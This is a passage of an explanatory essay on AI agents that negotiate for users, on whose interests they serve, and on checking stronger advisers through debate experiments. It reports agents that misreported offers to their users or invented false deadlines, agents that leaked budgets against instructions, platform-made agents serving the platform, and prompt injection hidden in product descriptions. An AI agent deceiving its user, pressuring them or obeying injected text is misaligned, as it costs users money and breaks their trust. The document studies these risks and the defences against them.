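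One remedy for unequal agents is to give everyone a decent one. Sharp and colleagues discuss a public agent, subsidies for private ones, and "universal basic agency", the idea that justice entitles every citizen to an agent good enough to be useful. A guaranteed minimum would help people compare offers and fill in forms, but it wouldn't put them on equal terms when negotiating with a company that has a much better agent. A government that relied on a single provider could also weaken competition and make it hard to switch later.

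A marketplace can also narrow the gap by giving both sides agents of similar ability. This would have removed most of the price advantage in Project Deal. It works best when the marketplace runs all the agents, since a company that brings its own has little reason to accept a weaker one. However, two weak agents may miss gains that better agents would have found. And even with equal agents, one side can still have an advantage if it has more data or a better alternative to the deal.

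### Whose interests does the agent serve?

A strong agent is only useful if it works for its user. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, point out that advertising platforms often supply the program that bids for advertisers in the platforms' own auctions. Such a program might serve the platform instead of the advertiser. A shop that provides a shopping assistant has the same conflict of interest. Guo and colleagues found that, even without deception, the AI design a platform prefers can leave consumers as a group worse off than without AI.

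An agent can also mislead its user without being designed to. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, with another language model playing the user. In 14.3 percent of games with a user present, the agent misreported something to its user or pressured them with false urgency. One agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another gave its user a two-minute deadline in a game with no time limit. This behavior was unrelated to how much the user earned, so a good result is not evidence that the agent was honest. Users can protect themselves by reading the offers instead of the agent's summary.

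On average, users who took part throughout still earned 13.7 percent more than users whose agents had only written instructions. Users who talked to the agent only once, at the start, got about half of that gain, and users who sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you" got none.

This seems to conflict with the chip-trading experiment, where users did worse by staying in control. But nearly all of Pan and colleagues' gains came from games about a single price, wage or sum of money, where a firmer position gets a bigger share. They found no clear gain in the two games where players had to find trades that suited both sides, which was the main task in the chip game. The simulated users may also have been better negotiators than ordinary people.

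The other side can use its messages to attack the agent. In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' simulation, sellers asked early on what the buyer's budget was. Many buyer agents answered despite instructions to avoid doing so, and some then paid more than the list price because the seller had raised its offer to match the budget. Anthropic also warns of *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a product description telling it to buy at once. A spending limit on the payment card is safer than one in the agent's instructions because it still holds if someone tricks the agent.

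Relying on one supplier is also risky. Sharp and colleagues note that people with few other resources will probably depend on their agents most, and so will suffer most if the service gets worse or stops. If many people use the same model, a seller that learns how it bargains can use that knowledge against all of them.

### Lying to one's own agent

Even with a loyal agent, a user might get a better price by telling it a lower limit than the real one, at the risk of losing a deal they would have wanted. In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' simulation, buyer agents with large budgets accepted offers too readily. Agents with the lowest budgets got an average discount nearly 9 percentage points larger than those with the highest.

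Kolumbus and Nisan show that even an agent that makes no such mistakes can give its user a reason to lie to it. They study agents that follow no-regret learning rules. Their idea also applies to Conitzer's game from the first section (Row's payoff is listed first).

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both users tell their agents the truth, the agents settle on Up and Left, and each user earns 1 a round. If Row's user instead claims that Down pays 4 against Left, when it really pays 0, the agents' average play settles at the mixed equilibrium of the false payoffs, where Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Left a quarter of the time. The lie makes Row's agent behave as if its user had committed to a mixed strategy, and Row's true average payoff rises to 2. A bigger lie raises it toward 2.5, the Stackelberg value, while Column's average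 falls to 0.5.

When both users lie to their agents, both can end up worse off. The table scales up Kolumbus and Nisan's example of two competing firms. Each unit costs $60 to make, and the market price is $120 minus $1 for every unit the two firms make. Each firm tells its agent what a unit costs, and the agent decides how many to make.

| Costs the firms report | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
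|---|---|---|
| $60 and $60 (both honest) | $400 | $400 |
| $45 and $60 | $450 | $225 |
| $48 and $48 | $288 | $288 |

A firm that understates its cost makes its agent produce more, and the rival's agent responds by producing less. But if both firms do this, their agents produce too much. The last row shows the equilibrium between the two firms, where both earn less than if they had reported their true costs.

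Choosing a profitable lie requires predicting how both agents will learn, which is the kind of reasoning the user wanted help with. A weaker reasoner will usually do better by reporting its preferences honestly and asking the agent whether a commitment would help.

### Checking a stronger adviser

A user can often check advice that they could never have worked out themselves. In the version of matching pennies where two heads pay Row 2, finding the safe mix took a linear program. If an adviser recommends that mix, Row only has to confirm that it pays 0.2 on average against both heads and tails. The adviser can also prove that no strategy guarantees more, by naming the mix Column can use to hold Row to that average. Row can check both claims with arithmetic, so Row doesn't have to trust the adviser.

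The difference in difficulty between solving a game and checking a solution is greater in general-sum games. Nobody knows a fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium in every game, but anyone with the payoff table of a two-player game can check a proposed equilibrium by testing whether either player would gain by switching to any single action.

Advice about a purchase rarely comes with proof. A car buyer can call another dealer to confirm that it has the same model for $8,500, but can't confirm an adviser's claim that this seller will never go below $9,000. A single adviser can also leave out facts that don't serve its interests.

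One response is to hear a second adviser who argues the opposite. AI safety researchers call this method *debate* and intend it to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Suppose an adviser's valuation rests on 1,000 steps of calculation, too many for the user to check, and a rival says the result is wrong. The user asks the first adviser for its result at the halfway point, and the rival says whether the error comes before or after it. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single step, which the user can check.

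Real arguments seldom divide so neatly, and experiments have had mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. In one pairing, the judge alone could solve 12.5 percent of the puzzles and the stronger model could solve 62.5 percent. The judge was given either just the stronger model's defense of its answer or that defense and the response of a critic, which could agree or disagree.

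The critic helped in three of the five pairings, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. It helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge tested its objections. In the other two pairings, the judges often only summarized what the critic said, and the critic made no difference. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and computers can check the answers to these problems but can't check most advice.

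Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also tested human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Then they either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that defended either the true or the false statement. About half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic.

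| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people who read a debate and took a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people, while a single adviser did not. But individuals who read a debate still did only moderately better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Debate helped some AI judges and may have harmed others, although Claude Sonnet 4's decline falls just short of statistical significance. A user who hands the judging to a cheap AI model therefore can't count on the same benefit.

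Carro and colleagues also had judges discuss their verdicts in groups. When the judges were similar, minorities that were right gave up their answer more often than minorities that were wrong. In diverse groups, wrong minorities gave up theirs more often. Someone weighing expensive advice could apply this by asking a second adviser from a different supplier for one specific objection, then checking that objection personally.
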